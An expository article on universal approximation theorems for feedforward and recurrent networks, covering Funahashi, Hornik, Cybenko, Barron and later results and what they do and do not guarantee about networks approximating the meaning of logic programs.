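# Universal approximation theorems for recurrent networks and what they guarantee about learned symbolic meaning

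## Networks, logic programs and what it means to approximate one

A universal approximation theorem is a proof that, for every target function of some kind and every error tolerance, a class of neural networks contains one that stays within that tolerance of the target. The best-known ones date from 1989 and concern networks through which signals pass once, from input to output. In the 1990s computer scientists applied these theorems to logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules, and proved that networks with feedback can approximate the meaning of certain logic programs. "Meaning" here has an exact mathematical definition, which determines the statements a program makes true.

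The work belongs to a long effort to join logic and neural networks, two traditions in artificial intelligence. Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda describe the two as complementary in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*. Logic handles structured objects well and has a developed theory of meaning, while networks can learn, adapt to new environments and degrade gracefully. A theorem connecting the two is therefore attractive, but how much it guarantees depends on a few definitions.

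### Feedforward and recurrent networks

A neural network is a collection of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold and applies a fixed function to the total. In a feedforward network the units stand in layers and signals travel one way. With one number x coming in, one layer of hidden units in the middle and one number going out, the network computes

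f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ φ(wⱼx − θⱼ)

where j runs over the hidden units, wⱼ is the weight into unit j, θⱼ is its threshold and cⱼ is the weight from unit j to the output. The function φ is a squashing function: it never decreases, and it approaches 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. Each hidden unit thus contributes something like a smoothed step, with a height, a steepness and a position that the weights determine. The whole network is a sum of such steps.

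A recurrent network takes its own state at one step as part of its input at the next. Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei (2026), in *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions*, use an update that comes down to

h(t) = ρ(A h(t−1) + B x(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the state at step t (a list of numbers), x(t) is the input at that step, A and B are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and ρ replaces every negative number with zero. A, B and b are the same at every step. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) still describes such networks as a fundamental framework for sequences, despite the emergence of the attention-based models behind today's chatbots.

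The recurrent networks in the logic programming results are simpler than the general formula. Hitzler and colleagues take a feedforward network that computes a function f and has as many outputs as inputs, then connect each output unit back to the matching input unit with weight 1. After receiving a starting value x, the network takes no further input and produces f(x), f(f(x)), f(f(f(x))) and so on. If the sequence settles on a value that f leaves unchanged, that value is the network's result.

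### What "approximate" requires

People often summarise the theorems as "a neural network can approximate any function". The summary omits several conditions, and each of them matters later.

One condition is a compact domain, which for sets of numbers means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. A sum of finitely many squashing units is bounded, so no such network stays close to the function f(x) = x along the entire number line, though many do between 0 and 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a more general reason for requiring compactness. A continuous function on a compact domain is *uniformly* continuous, meaning that for any tolerance there is one step size, good everywhere on the domain, over which the function changes by less than that tolerance. A proof can then cut the domain into finitely many pieces of that size and approximate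 the function on each piece.

The target must also be continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. If it jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, a network with a continuous φ cannot match the jump, so near that point its error must exceed one half or come arbitrarily close to it, however many units the network has. This condition is the difficult one for logic programs, and Hitzler and colleagues devote much of their paper to working out which programs meet it.

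Uniform approximation means that the *largest* error over the whole domain is below the tolerance. A bound on the average error is a weaker guarantee since, as Zhao notes, a network with a small average error may still behave badly on inputs that hardly ever occur. That would be a serious weakness in a recurrent network, because its output becomes its next input and nothing keeps the sequence away from those rare inputs.

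A class of networks is a universal approximator on a compact domain K if, for every continuous function g on K and every tolerance ε > 0, some network f in the class satisfies |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for all x in K. Funahashi proved that networks with one hidden layer have this property, as did Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*.

The order of "for every" and "there exists" matters in the theorem. The network comes last, so it may depend on both the function and the tolerance. For half the tolerance, the theorem guarantees another network, typically a larger one, but the two need not be related. It does not guarantee one network that reaches every accuracy. Abadie and colleagues prove that stronger result for continuous functions on the interval from −1 to 1, where a single recurrent network with fixed weights gains accuracy by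 running longer. The classical results about logic programs are of the weaker kind.

### A program for even and odd numbers

Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler (2007), in *Connectionist Model Generation*, illustrate their method with a program of three lines:

```
e(0).
e(s(X)) if o(X).
o(X) if not e(X).
```

Here s means "the number after", so s(0) is 1 and s(s(0)) is 2. The first line is the fact that 0 is even. The second line means that a number is even if the number before it is odd, and the third means that a number is odd if it is not even. In each rule, logicians call the part before "if" the head and the part after it the body.

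A ground atom is a statement of this language that contains no variable, such as e(0) or o(s(s(0))), "2 is odd". There are infinitely many, because one can go on applying s forever. (From here on, e(2) is short for e(s(s(0))), and likewise for other numbers.)

An interpretation assigns true or false to every ground atom, so it can also be treated as the set of atoms it makes true. It need not be sensible. For example, one interpretation makes every number odd and none even. *The Minimal Model*, by Brass, explains why only the truth values can be chosen. In a Herbrand interpretation, the kind used here, the constant 0 stands for itself and s only builds longer terms, which leaves only the predicates, here e and o, to interpret.

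The consequence operator T_P maps an interpretation I to a new one in which the facts and the head of every rule whose body is true in I are true, and everything else is false. Apt, Blair and Walker, in *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge*, describe the result as the immediate conclusions of I, those that follow by applying a rule only once. An atom that was true in I becomes false unless it is a fact or some rule derives it again.

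Suppose that everything is false to begin with. On the first application e(0) becomes true because it is a fact. The second rule yields nothing, since no number is odd yet. The third makes every number odd, 0 included, since no number was even. On the next application o(0) disappears, because e(0) is now true, but every number from 1 upwards becomes even, because the one before it was odd. Carrying on in this way gives the following (T for true, F for false):

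| Applications of T_P | e(0) | o(0) | e(1) | o(1) | e(2) | o(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| 1 | T | T | F | T | F | T |
| 2 | T | F | T | T | T | T |
| 3 | T | F | F | F | T | F |
| 4 | T | F | F | T | F | F |
| 5 | T | F | F | T | T | T |
| 6 | T | F | F | T | T | F |

The early rows make no sense as arithmetic, but each application settles at least one more column, working from the left, and after six applications all six columns have their final values. Bader and colleagues number the atoms in this same order, giving e(0) the number 1, o(0) the number 2, e(1) the number 3 and so on. This numbering is a level mapping, and under it every rule's head has a higher level than the atom in its body. For example, o(1), at level 4, depends only on e(1), at level 3, which depends only on o(0), at level 2. A program that has a level mapping with this property is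 acyclic. The columns settle from left to right because once the atoms up to some level are right, the next application gives the next atom its correct value too.

Because there are infinitely many atoms, no finite number of applications of T_P settles them all. But T_P leaves exactly one interpretation unchanged, in which, as expected, e is true of the even numbers and o is true of the odd numbers. An interpretation that T_P leaves unchanged is called a supported model, and logic programmers usually take it as the program's intended meaning.

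An ordinary model only has to make a rule's head true whenever its body is true. The interpretation that makes every ground atom true is therefore a model, although it makes 0 odd. It is not supported, because one application of T_P removes all the odd atoms. Apt and colleagues show the same difference with the one-line program "p if not q". Making only p true gives a model, and so does making only q true, but the program has no rule that concludes q, so only the model with p is supported.

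Recurrent networks and T_P can both be run by applying a fixed map repeatedly, and in both cases the result of interest is a fixed point of that map. If a program has finitely many ground atoms, one can use this similarity directly by giving each atom its own unit. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, do this by hand for the program "A; C if A; C if B". One constant input keeps unit A on and another keeps unit B off, a hidden unit turns on when A or B is on, and unit C follows the hidden unit. If only A is on at the start, the hidden unit turns on after one update and C after two, and then nothing changes. In this final state A and C are on and B is off, which corresponds to the program's supported model.

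The even/odd program cannot be handled this way, because it has infinitely many ground atoms and a network has finitely many units. Theorists instead use a rule called an embedding to turn each whole interpretation into a number or a short list of numbers. T_P then becomes a function on numbers, so a universal approximation theorem can apply to it.

### Existence, construction, learning, interpretation

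Even if the theorem applies to the even/odd program for some tolerance, we should still distinguish four questions about the resulting network.

Does a suitable network exist? This is what the theorem settles, and it settles it completely.

Constructing the network requires a procedure that takes the program and the tolerance and produces the weights. Bader and colleagues call the original existence result for acyclic logic programs "purely theoretical" because it gives no way to build the network, and they supply a construction of their own. Zhao points out that a universal approximation theorem also leaves open how many units the network needs and what values its weights take, and that a theorem requiring exponentially many units can be correct but of no practical use.

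Training a network usually starts from examples, which here would be pairs of an interpretation and the result of applying T_P to it, and adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error. Zhao divides the problem of learning the network into two questions: whether training finds weights that fit the examples, and whether the fit carries over to other cases. An explicit construction of the network settles neither question. D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that a program written into a network's weights can disappear when the network is trained further on data, and that no mathematical guarantee rules this out. Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that failures in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units or a target that the input does not determine. That is a fair inference, but it means the theorem covers almost none of the practical difficulties.

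Whether an observer can interpret the network, in the sense of reading its states as statements about e and o, probably depends on where the network came from. Hitzler and colleagues remark that logic programs have a well-developed semantic theory, whereas it is much less clear how to give a neural network a well-defined meaning of comparable importance. Someone who builds a network by hand has already decided what its units stand for, but training involves no such decision, so the observer of a trained network has to find an interpretation and defend it.

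### Three senses of symbolic meaning

The word "meaning" adds another difficulty, because people who ask whether a network has captured a program's meaning may have different things in mind.

People who say that a network captures a logic program's meaning may mean that it computes the program's function. Given the number that encodes an interpretation I, the network outputs a number close to the one that encodes T_P(I). Only inputs and outputs matter in this sense, so two networks with entirely different hidden layers capture the program's meaning equally well if both stay within the tolerance.

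A more demanding idea is that the network's internal states stand for the program's symbols. This requires a decoding, a rule by which an observer reads a state as an interpretation. In the small network for A, B and C, the decoding is obvious, with one unit per atom. In general there is a choice of decodings, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense show that if any decoding is allowed, any network that settles into a single stable state can "encode" any body of statements, because an observer can stipulate that the state stands for the models of those statements. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022) therefore rules out arbitrary associations between states and interpretations and calls for constraints that suit the network and the logic, though it is harder to say which constraints are enough.

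The third possibility is that the symbols refer to things in the world. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, argued that a system of symbols can be open to systematic interpretation and still have no meaning of its own, only meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where each entry leads to more signs that the learner does not understand. The even/odd program has the same problem. If X counts the moves made so far in a game of chess, e can be read as "White is to move" and o as "Black is to move", and the three lines are still true. T_P and the supported model do not change, so a network that approximates the program under one reading also approximates it under the other. If e is about numbers, that is because the reader interprets it that way. Harnad did think networks could help fix reference by learning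 to detect categories of objects from sensory input, but that is a different task from approximating T_P.

Of these senses, a universal approximation theorem bears directly only on computing the function. Funahashi's theorem concerns functions from numbers to numbers and contains no atoms, rules or interpretations. A mathematician introduces these by choosing an embedding, which also provides a way to read the output number back as an interpretation. This decoding in the logic programming results is the mathematician's stipulation, and it covers only the network's input and output. The hidden units appear in the theorem as the terms of a sum, and any weights that meet the tolerance will do, whether or not anyone could match a single hidden unit to e or to o. The theorem does not involve reference to the world.

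## Existence theorems for feedforward networks: Funahashi and Hornik

Three papers published in 1989 proved, by quite different methods, that one hidden layer is enough for universal approximation. They are Funahashi's *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, Cybenko's *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and the paper by Hornik and colleagues already mentioned. Until then, advocates of neural networks had often cited Kolmogorov's 1957 theorem, which expresses any continuous function of several variables exactly through sums and functions of one variable. Hornik and colleagues object that this representation needs a different, unknown one-variable function for each target. The 1989 theorems fix the activation function φ in advance, as engineers do before adding hidden units until the error is small enough.

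With several inputs, the product wⱼx in the network formula becomes a weighted sum of the inputs, wⱼ·x. All three theorems establish universal approximation with a uniform bound on the error but differ in their conditions on φ and on the domain.

| Theorem | Condition on φ | Domain | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funahashi | continuous, bounded, never decreasing, not constant | any compact set | an integral formula from Fourier analysis |
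| Hornik and colleagues | never decreasing, tends to 0 on the left and 1 on the right; may have jumps | any compact set | Stone–Weierstrass theorem |
| Cybenko | continuous, tends to 0 on the left and 1 on the right; may rise and fall in between | the unit cube | Hahn–Banach and Riesz theorems |

The logistic function φ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the usual choice at the time, meets all three conditions. Funahashi also extends his theorem to networks with several outputs. The recurrent networks for logic programs need this extension because they feed every output back to an input.

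In general, a network can only approximate its target function. As Funahashi points out, a network of logistic units computes a smooth function, so it cannot exactly reproduce a target with a corner, such as |x|. On finite domains, however, Hornik and colleagues show that n hidden units can match any function exactly at n given points, provided φ actually reaches 0 and 1. A program with k ground atoms has 2ᵏ interpretations, so an exact network for its consequence operator exists, though by this count it could need 2ᵏ hidden units.

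### Fitting a parabola with bumps

With a single input, one can build the network by hand. Let φ be the logistic function and k a large number. The unit φ(k(x − a)) is close to 0 on the left of a and close to 1 on the right, and it changes over a distance of a few multiples of 1/k. Subtracting a second unit gives

φ(k(x − a)) − φ(k(x − b))

which is close to 1 between a and b and close to 0 elsewhere. This is a bump, and it costs two hidden units.

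Ten bumps can approximate g(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1 to within 0.1. Each bump covers a piece of length 0.1 and has the value of g at the midpoint as its height, so the heights are 0.05², 0.15² and so on up to 0.95². The first bump starts at −1 and the last ends at 2, which keeps their outer edges well away from the domain. Over each piece the sum of the bumps is nearly constant while g rises. The worst error is 0.0975, at x = 1, where g is 1 and the sum is about 0.95² = 0.9025. Where two bumps meet, the sum passes from one height to the next and stays within the tolerance. With k = 200, the blurred edges add less than a millionth to the worst error, so twenty hidden units are enough.

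For a tolerance of 0.01, the same construction uses 100 pieces, 200 hidden units and k = 2000. The worst error is then 1 − 0.995² = 0.009975.

Half of these units are unnecessary. Each bump falls where the next one rises, so one unit, weighted by the difference between the two heights, can replace both. The last edge, at 2, has no effect on the domain. That leaves 10 units for the first tolerance and 100 for the second. By Zhao's general count for step functions, about ρ/ε steps on the unit interval achieve a tolerance of ε if g magnifies the distance between any two inputs at most ρ times. Funahashi gives the same kind of proof in an appendix, first approximating the target by a step function and then replacing each step with a steep sigmoid.

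This recipe fails with two inputs. A hidden unit responds only to the weighted sum w·x, so its graph is a cliff that runs in a straight line across the plane. The difference of two parallel cliffs is an endless ridge, but the recipe needs a hill over one small square. A general proof has to show that sums of ridges running in many directions can approximate any continuous function. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) judge this the harder part of the problem in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*.

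### How the three proofs work

Funahashi starts from a formula that Irie and Miyake had published in 1988. It expresses the target g as an integral over all possible weights w and thresholds w₀:

g(x) = ∫∫ ψ(w·x − w₀) · G(w) e^(i w₀) / ((2π)ⁿ Ψ(1)) dw₀ dw

Here n is the number of inputs, and G and Ψ are the Fourier transforms of g and ψ, which describe each function as a mixture of waves. The integral is like a network with a continuum of hidden units, in which G(w) determines how much each unit contributes. The formula requires the total area under |ψ| to be finite, but the area under a sigmoid is infinite because it stays near 1 as its input grows. Funahashi therefore uses the difference of two shifted sigmoids as ψ, the same bump as in the parabola example. He then smooths the target slightly so that G decays quickly, restricts the integral to a large box, and approximates it by a finite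 sum over a grid. Each grid point contributes one bump, which takes two hidden units. He bounds the error of every stage uniformly over the domain, so the total error is also uniformly bounded.

The Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which Hornik and colleagues use, is about families of continuous functions on a compact set. Suppose that adding, multiplying or scaling members of the family never leads out of it, that for any two points some member takes different values there, and that at no point are all members zero. Then the family contains functions uniformly close to every continuous function. Sums of hidden units fail the condition on multiplication, since the product of two units is generally not a sum of units. The authors therefore begin with networks that may multiply units together, and afterwards remove the products. For this they let φ be the cosine, because

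cos a · cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b)

turns every product back into a sum. Only a bounded stretch of each cosine matters on a compact domain, and a finite sum of squashing functions can imitate that stretch as closely as one likes.

Cybenko argues by contradiction. Suppose networks could not closely approximate some continuous function. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is then a linear rule L that assigns a number to every continuous function and gives 0 for every network, but not for every function. By the Riesz theorem, L amounts to integrating against a signed measure μ, a distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube. Every hidden unit therefore has integral 0 against μ. As a unit becomes steeper, it approaches the function that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, so μ puts a total mass of 0 on each side of every such boundary, and therefore on every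 slab between two parallel ones. Sums of slabs can approximate waves, so every wave also has integral 0 against μ. Only the zero measure has this property, so L is 0 for all functions, which is a contradiction. The proof applies generally and shows that an approximating network exists, but it does not construct one.

### Which activation functions work

Hornik (1991) showed that φ need not be a sigmoid; any continuous, bounded and nonconstant function works. Leshno and colleagues then proved that, under a mild restriction on φ's discontinuities, networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on every compact set if and only if φ is not a polynomial. This result covers ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which the earlier theorems exclude because it is unbounded.

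One direction is easy. If φ is a polynomial of degree 3, for example, each hidden unit computes a polynomial of degree at most 3, and so does any sum of them, however many there are. In the other direction, suppose first that φ is smooth. With one input, the expression

[φ((w + h)x − θ) − φ(wx − θ)] / h

is a network with two hidden units. As h shrinks it approaches x·φ′(wx − θ), and setting w = 0 leaves a constant multiple of x. Repeating the step k times gives a multiple of xᵏ. The multiple is nonzero for a suitable θ, because only a polynomial has a derivative that vanishes everywhere. Networks can thus approximate every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's classical theorem polynomials can approximate every continuous function. (The price is an output weight of order 1/hᵏ, which grows without limit as the approximation improves.) The authors handle a φ that is not smooth by first averaging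 it over nearby points.

The thresholds are also essential. Leshno and colleagues note that if φ is the sine and there are no thresholds, every network computes an odd function, one with f(−x) = −f(x). Such a network cannot closely approximate the cosine on the interval from −1 to 1.

The same paper includes a remark that, for some continuous φ, a single hidden unit can approximate any continuous function on any interval to any tolerance. One can picture the graph of φ as containing, one after another along the number line, samples of functions close to every possible target, with the weight and threshold selecting the right stretch. A network with few units is therefore not necessarily simple, since the information may be stored in one very precise threshold.

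For deep networks the condition on φ is weaker still. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia et al., 2026) considers "definable" networks, roughly those whose building blocks do not oscillate infinitely often. If parts of the network can run in parallel, such a class is universal if and only if it contains at least one operation that is not affine, meaning not just a weighted sum plus a constant. Squaring fails with one hidden layer but works in a deep network, because each further layer can raise the polynomial's degree. The result also covers networks with attention, and the paper concludes that approximation power is a poor basis for choosing between architectures because nearly all of them have it. By the same reasoning, a network's ability to approximate the consequence operator is hardly evidence that its architecture suits logic.

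### Large errors on small sets

The results so far concern continuous targets and uniform error. Hornik and colleagues also cover measurable functions, a far larger class that includes functions with jumps and practically any other function that comes up in applications. They measure distance differently for this class. Given a probability distribution μ over the inputs, two functions are within ε of each other if the probability that they differ by more than ε is less than ε. Where they do differ by more than ε, the difference can be any size.

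A network can be close to its target by this measure and still be far off at some inputs. Suppose the target on the interval from 0 to 1 is a step function, equal to 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 from there on, and all inputs are equally likely. A network with one logistic unit, φ(1000(x − 0.5)), has an error above 0.01 only within about 0.0046 of the jump. That region has probability 0.0092, so the network is within 0.01 of the target by this measure. But at x = 0.5 it outputs 0.5, while the target is 1. A steeper unit narrows the region of large error, but the error at x = 0.5 is still 0.5.

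The proof for measurable functions relies on Lusin's theorem, which says that a measurable function is continuous on the inputs that remain after removing a set of small probability. The network approximates the function uniformly on those remaining inputs. Cybenko proves a similar result for classification, and warns that it limits the total size of the misclassified region but not its location. For a single closed region, he confines the mistakes to a thin band around it by approximating a continuous function that slopes from 1 down to 0 just outside the region.

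With feedback, a rare error of this kind can become a frequent one. For example, the map f(x) = x/2 + 1/4 halves the distance to 0.5 at every step, so repeated application converges to the fixed point 0.5. A network might agree with f except within 0.004 of 0.5, where it outputs 1. With uniformly distributed inputs, the faulty set has probability 0.008, and the network is within 0.01 of f. But starting from 1, the network reaches 0.5039 after seven steps, which is in the faulty set, and returns to 1 on the eighth. It repeats this cycle forever, so it makes an error on one step in eight.

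A uniform bound of 0.01 would rule this out, so it matters whether the chosen embedding makes a logic program's consequence operator continuous. If it does, Funahashi's theorem and the uniform half of the result by Hornik and colleagues both apply. If the operator is merely measurable, only the weaker guarantee remains.

### Weights, uniqueness and behaviour outside the domain

Even the uniform theorems give little information about the network itself. Funahashi's proof does in principle provide a method for constructing the network, but the method requires the Fourier transform of the target function, so one must already know that function completely. Leshno and colleagues state explicitly that their paper is not about learning.

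The network is also not unique. The 20-unit and 10-unit networks for the parabola compute almost the same function on the domain, and renumbering the hidden units of either gives another network with identical outputs. There may not even be a best network of a given size. Funahashi and Nakamura (1992), in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*, cite the product xy, which four logistic hidden units can approximate to any accuracy on a compact set but never compute exactly. One such approximation uses units with inputs a + δ(x + y), a − δ(x + y), a + δ(x − y) and a − δ(x − y), for a fixed a ≠ 0 and a small δ. Adding the first two outputs, subtracting the other two and dividing by 4δ²φ″(a) gives approximately xy. The error tends to zero as δ does, but the output weights grow like 1/δ², so the networks do not converge to a limiting network.

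The theorems guarantee nothing outside the domain. The 20-unit network for x² outputs about 0.9 between 1 and 2, and about 0 beyond that. At x = 3, where the target is 9, the 10-unit network outputs about 0.9, even though the two networks agree almost perfectly between 0 and 1. If a recurrent network's state drifts even slightly outside the domain, none of these bounds apply, so a theorem about networks running over time must cover that case.

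### How many units

At the end of his paper, Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms" because of the number of inputs. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, illustrate how quickly a grid grows with dimension. At a spacing of 0.01, it takes 100 points on the unit interval and 10¹⁰ in a five-dimensional cube. In a construction that places one bump over each cell, the number of bumps grows equally fast.

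Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a large class of targets for which networks do much better. For a function g with Fourier transform ĝ, he defines

C = ∫ |ω| |ĝ(ω)| dω

which weights each wave in g by its frequency and so measures how strongly g oscillates. For a single wave cos(ω·x), C is just the size of ω. If C is finite, then for every n there is a network with n sigmoidal hidden units whose mean squared error on a ball of radius r is at most

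(2rC)² / n

under any probability distribution on the ball. The idea is to write g as an average over infinitely many hidden units and draw n of them at random. As with an opinion poll, the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/n.

The number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. Reducing the typical error tenfold means reducing the squared error a hundredfold, which by this bound takes 100 times as many units. Barron compares this with methods that fix their n building blocks in advance and adjust only the output weights. For the worst functions in his class, the squared error of such methods cannot fall faster than about (1/n)^(2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With five inputs, the same tenfold improvement takes 100,000 times as many building blocks.

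The assumption on the target is a real restriction, however. A finite C requires the function to be continuously differentiable, which excludes steps and corners, and Barron acknowledges that C itself can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The bound also concerns average error, so it has the weakness that the feedback example exposed. As for finding the weights, he shows that one can fit the units one at a time without losing the rate, but he knew of no algorithm that provably does so in polynomial time. (How many examples training needs is a separate question.)

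Smoothness is a crude guide to how hard a function is to approximate. Kratsios and colleagues compare the square root with a typical path of Brownian motion, the jagged random curve that models a drifting particle. The two are equally smooth by the usual measure, so the classical theory predicts on the order of 1/ε² units to approximate either within ε. Kratsios and colleagues instead count the elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and maxima, that a procedure needs to compute the target within ε. They then convert the procedure, operation by operation, into a network with error at most 2ε and a size they can bound explicitly. This lowers the estimate for the square root to the order of 1/ε. For the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a graph of k points, the number of nonzero weights grows only like log(1/ε), whereas the bound based on smoothness grows like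 a power of 1/ε whose exponent is proportional to k².

This way of counting seems better suited to logic programs, whose consequence operators come from explicit rules. In the even/odd program, each atom's new value depends on at most one other atom, so updating the first k atoms takes about k elementary steps. But the network receives those atoms encoded as a number, and the computation needed to decode them depends on the embedding.

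## Existence theorems for recurrent networks over finite and unlimited time

Suppose a process moves from each state x to the next state f(x), where f is a fixed rule such as the consequence operator or a procedure for updating a weather forecast every hour. If f is continuous, some feedforward network f̂ is uniformly close to it on a compact domain. Feeding the network's output back as its input produces f̂(x), f̂(f̂(x)) and so on. Proving that this sequence stays close to the true one is the hard part, because from the second step onwards the network starts from a state that is already slightly wrong.

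### How errors accumulate

Let ε be the largest error the network makes in one step, and let λ be a Lipschitz constant of f, so that f magnifies the distance between two states at most λ times. Write xₙ for the true state after n steps, yₙ for the network's state and eₙ for the distance between them. Both start at the same point, so e₀ = 0. After that,

eₙ₊₁ = |f(xₙ) − f̂(yₙ)| ≤ |f(xₙ) − f(yₙ)| + |f(yₙ) − f̂(yₙ)| ≤ λeₙ + ε

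At each step f magnifies the old error at most λ times, and the network adds a new error of at most ε. Hence e₁ ≤ ε, e₂ ≤ ε(1 + λ), e₃ ≤ ε(1 + λ + λ²), and in general

eₙ ≤ ε(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

if λ is not 1. If λ = 1, the bound is nε. For ε = 10⁻⁶ it takes these values:

| Steps | λ = 1/2 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.0000019 | 0.000005 | 0.000031 |
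| 10 | just under 0.000002 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 20 | just under 0.000002 | 0.00002 | 1.05 |

The error can equal this bound. If f(x) = 2x and the network computes 2x + ε, its error after n steps is ε(2ⁿ − 1). Keeping the error below 0.01 for 20 steps requires an ε of about 10⁻⁸, and each further step roughly halves the largest allowable ε. The feedforward theorems cover every positive ε, so a sufficiently accurate network exists for any fixed number of steps, but the same network may not be accurate enough for one more step.

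If λ is below 1, f is a contraction and the error never exceeds ε/(1 − λ), however long the network runs. The map x/2 + 1/4 from the previous section is an example. A network uniformly within 0.01 of it stays within 0.02 of the true sequence forever. (The same formula will give the bound for logic programs.)

This assumes that the network's state never leaves the domain on which f̂ is accurate. The map x/2 + 1/4 sends the interval from 0 to 1 into the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, so an error of 0.01 cannot carry the state outside. In general there may be no such margin, so the proof has to create one. Aguiar, Das and Johansson (2023), in *Universal approximation of flows of control systems by recurrent neural networks*, fix the final tolerance and the number of steps N, then follow the set of all possible true states forward for N steps. They add a margin around each of these sets as wide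 as the error that could have accumulated by that step, which they compute with the recursion above. They choose the network last and require it to be accurate on the union of the enlarged sets. This order avoids a circular argument, since the width of the margin depends on the Lipschitz constant, which depends on the domain. N must be finite because a union of infinitely many such sets might be unbounded, and then no feedforward theorem would apply.

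### Discrete systems with inputs

Many processes also respond to outside influences and reveal only part of their state. Schäfer and Zimmermann (2006), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Are Universal Approximators*, describe them by two equations,

s(t+1) = g(s(t), u(t)) and y(t) = h(s(t))

where s is the hidden state, u the input and y the output that an observer can measure. They approximate such a system with a network of the form

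s(t+1) = φ(A s(t) + B u(t) − θ) and y(t) = C s(t)

in which φ is a continuous squashing function.

A feedforward theorem does not immediately give a network of this form. It approximates g by an expression V φ(W s + B u − θ), which ends with a table of output weights V, whereas the recurrent update ends with φ. Schäfer and Zimmermann therefore change what counts as the state. Instead of the approximate state s they keep the activities s′ of the hidden units, from which s = V s′ follows. The update becomes

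s′(t+1) = φ(WV s′(t) + B u(t) − θ)

and this has the required form, with A = WV. The price is a larger state. If the original system has two state variables and the feedforward network needs 200 hidden units, the recurrent network's state consists of 200 numbers.

The output function h may be nonlinear, but the network can only output a weighted sum of its state. The construction therefore adds a second block of units that computes whatever h requires from the previous state and input, and C is applied only to this block.

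As stated, the theorem allows g to be any measurable function. But the proof uses a uniform bound on the error in approximating g, and the feedforward theorem of Hornik and colleagues provides one only if g is continuous. The proof therefore holds for continuous systems run for a fixed number of steps.

Even then, the guarantee covers only inputs and outputs. *Learning Stochastic Dynamics with Statistics-Informed Neural Network* (2022) states explicitly that, given the same inputs, the outputs of the network and the system match closely, but their internal states may differ. In Schäfer and Zimmermann's own construction, multiplying the network's state by V approximately recovers the system's state, so an observer who knows V can decode it. But V comes from the construction, and other networks may satisfy the theorem's conclusion without having any such table of weights.

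### Continuous time

In continuous time there is no next state. The rule F gives the rate of change instead, x′ = F(x), and the network has to follow the resulting curve, or trajectory. Funahashi and Nakamura, whose theorem appeared in a journal in 1993, use networks of the form

u′ = −u/τ + W σ(u)

where σ is a smooth sigmoid. Left alone, the internal state of each unit decays towards zero, at a speed that the constant τ determines, while weighted signals from the units push it up or down.

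Their theorem covers systems with n variables and a continuously differentiable F, whose trajectories stay in a compact set up to some finite time T. For every tolerance ε, there is a network with n output units and some number N of hidden units whose output units, given a suitable initial state, stay within ε of the true trajectory until time T.

The proof begins with a feedforward network, Aσ(Bx + θ), that approximates F. Adding −x/τ changes it very little if τ is large. The result is still not a recurrent network of the required form, because σ acts on the combinations Bx + θ and not on the states of units. Funahashi and Nakamura therefore introduce N hidden units whose states are these combinations, z = Bx + θ. Since z′ = Bx′, the whole system becomes

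x′ = −x/τ + Aσ(z)

z′ = −z/τ + BAσ(z) + θ/τ

For large τ the last term is also negligible, and leaving it out gives a recurrent network with n + N units.

*Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (2015) points out that all the recurrent loops in this network lie in the block BA, which connects hidden units to hidden units. The output units send nothing back, so changing an output unit's state halfway through a run would not affect the hidden units. This matters when an observer claims to have found a network's symbols in some set of units, because the state is easiest to read from the output units, yet they play no part in computing later states.

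For the error over time, Funahashi and Nakamura use a standard result on differential equations. If the rates of change differ by at most ε and F has Lipschitz constant L, the trajectories differ at time t by at most

(ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

This is the continuous counterpart of the formula for λ above 1. With L = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, it exceeds 1 shortly before t = 14.

Funahashi and Nakamura also show that a network's outputs can trace any continuous curve over a finite time. The curve may cross itself, which a trajectory of x′ = F(x) cannot do, so they add time as an extra coordinate, which removes the crossings. A network that reproduces one finite record this way may have nothing in common with the process that generated the record.

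### Stable systems over unlimited time

The exponential bound is often far larger than the actual error. For x′ = −x, whose trajectories all approach 0, L = 1 and the bound grows without limit. But if a network's rate of change is wrong by at most ε, the total error never exceeds ε, because the decay continually shrinks earlier errors. The Lipschitz constant cannot reflect this because it measures only how much the rates at two states differ, not whether the difference pushes the states together or apart.

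Hanson and Raginsky (2020), in *Universal Simulation of Stable Dynamical Systems by Recurrent Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks can reproduce trajectories of suitably stable systems over unlimited time. Hanson (2020), in *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps and Dynamical Systems by Neural Network Architectures*, gives the full argument. The system must be *incrementally stable*, meaning that trajectories with the same input but different starting points converge at a rate that depends only on how far apart they began. The proof also requires small deviations to fade fast enough that their remaining effect, summed over all future time, has a finite total, b.

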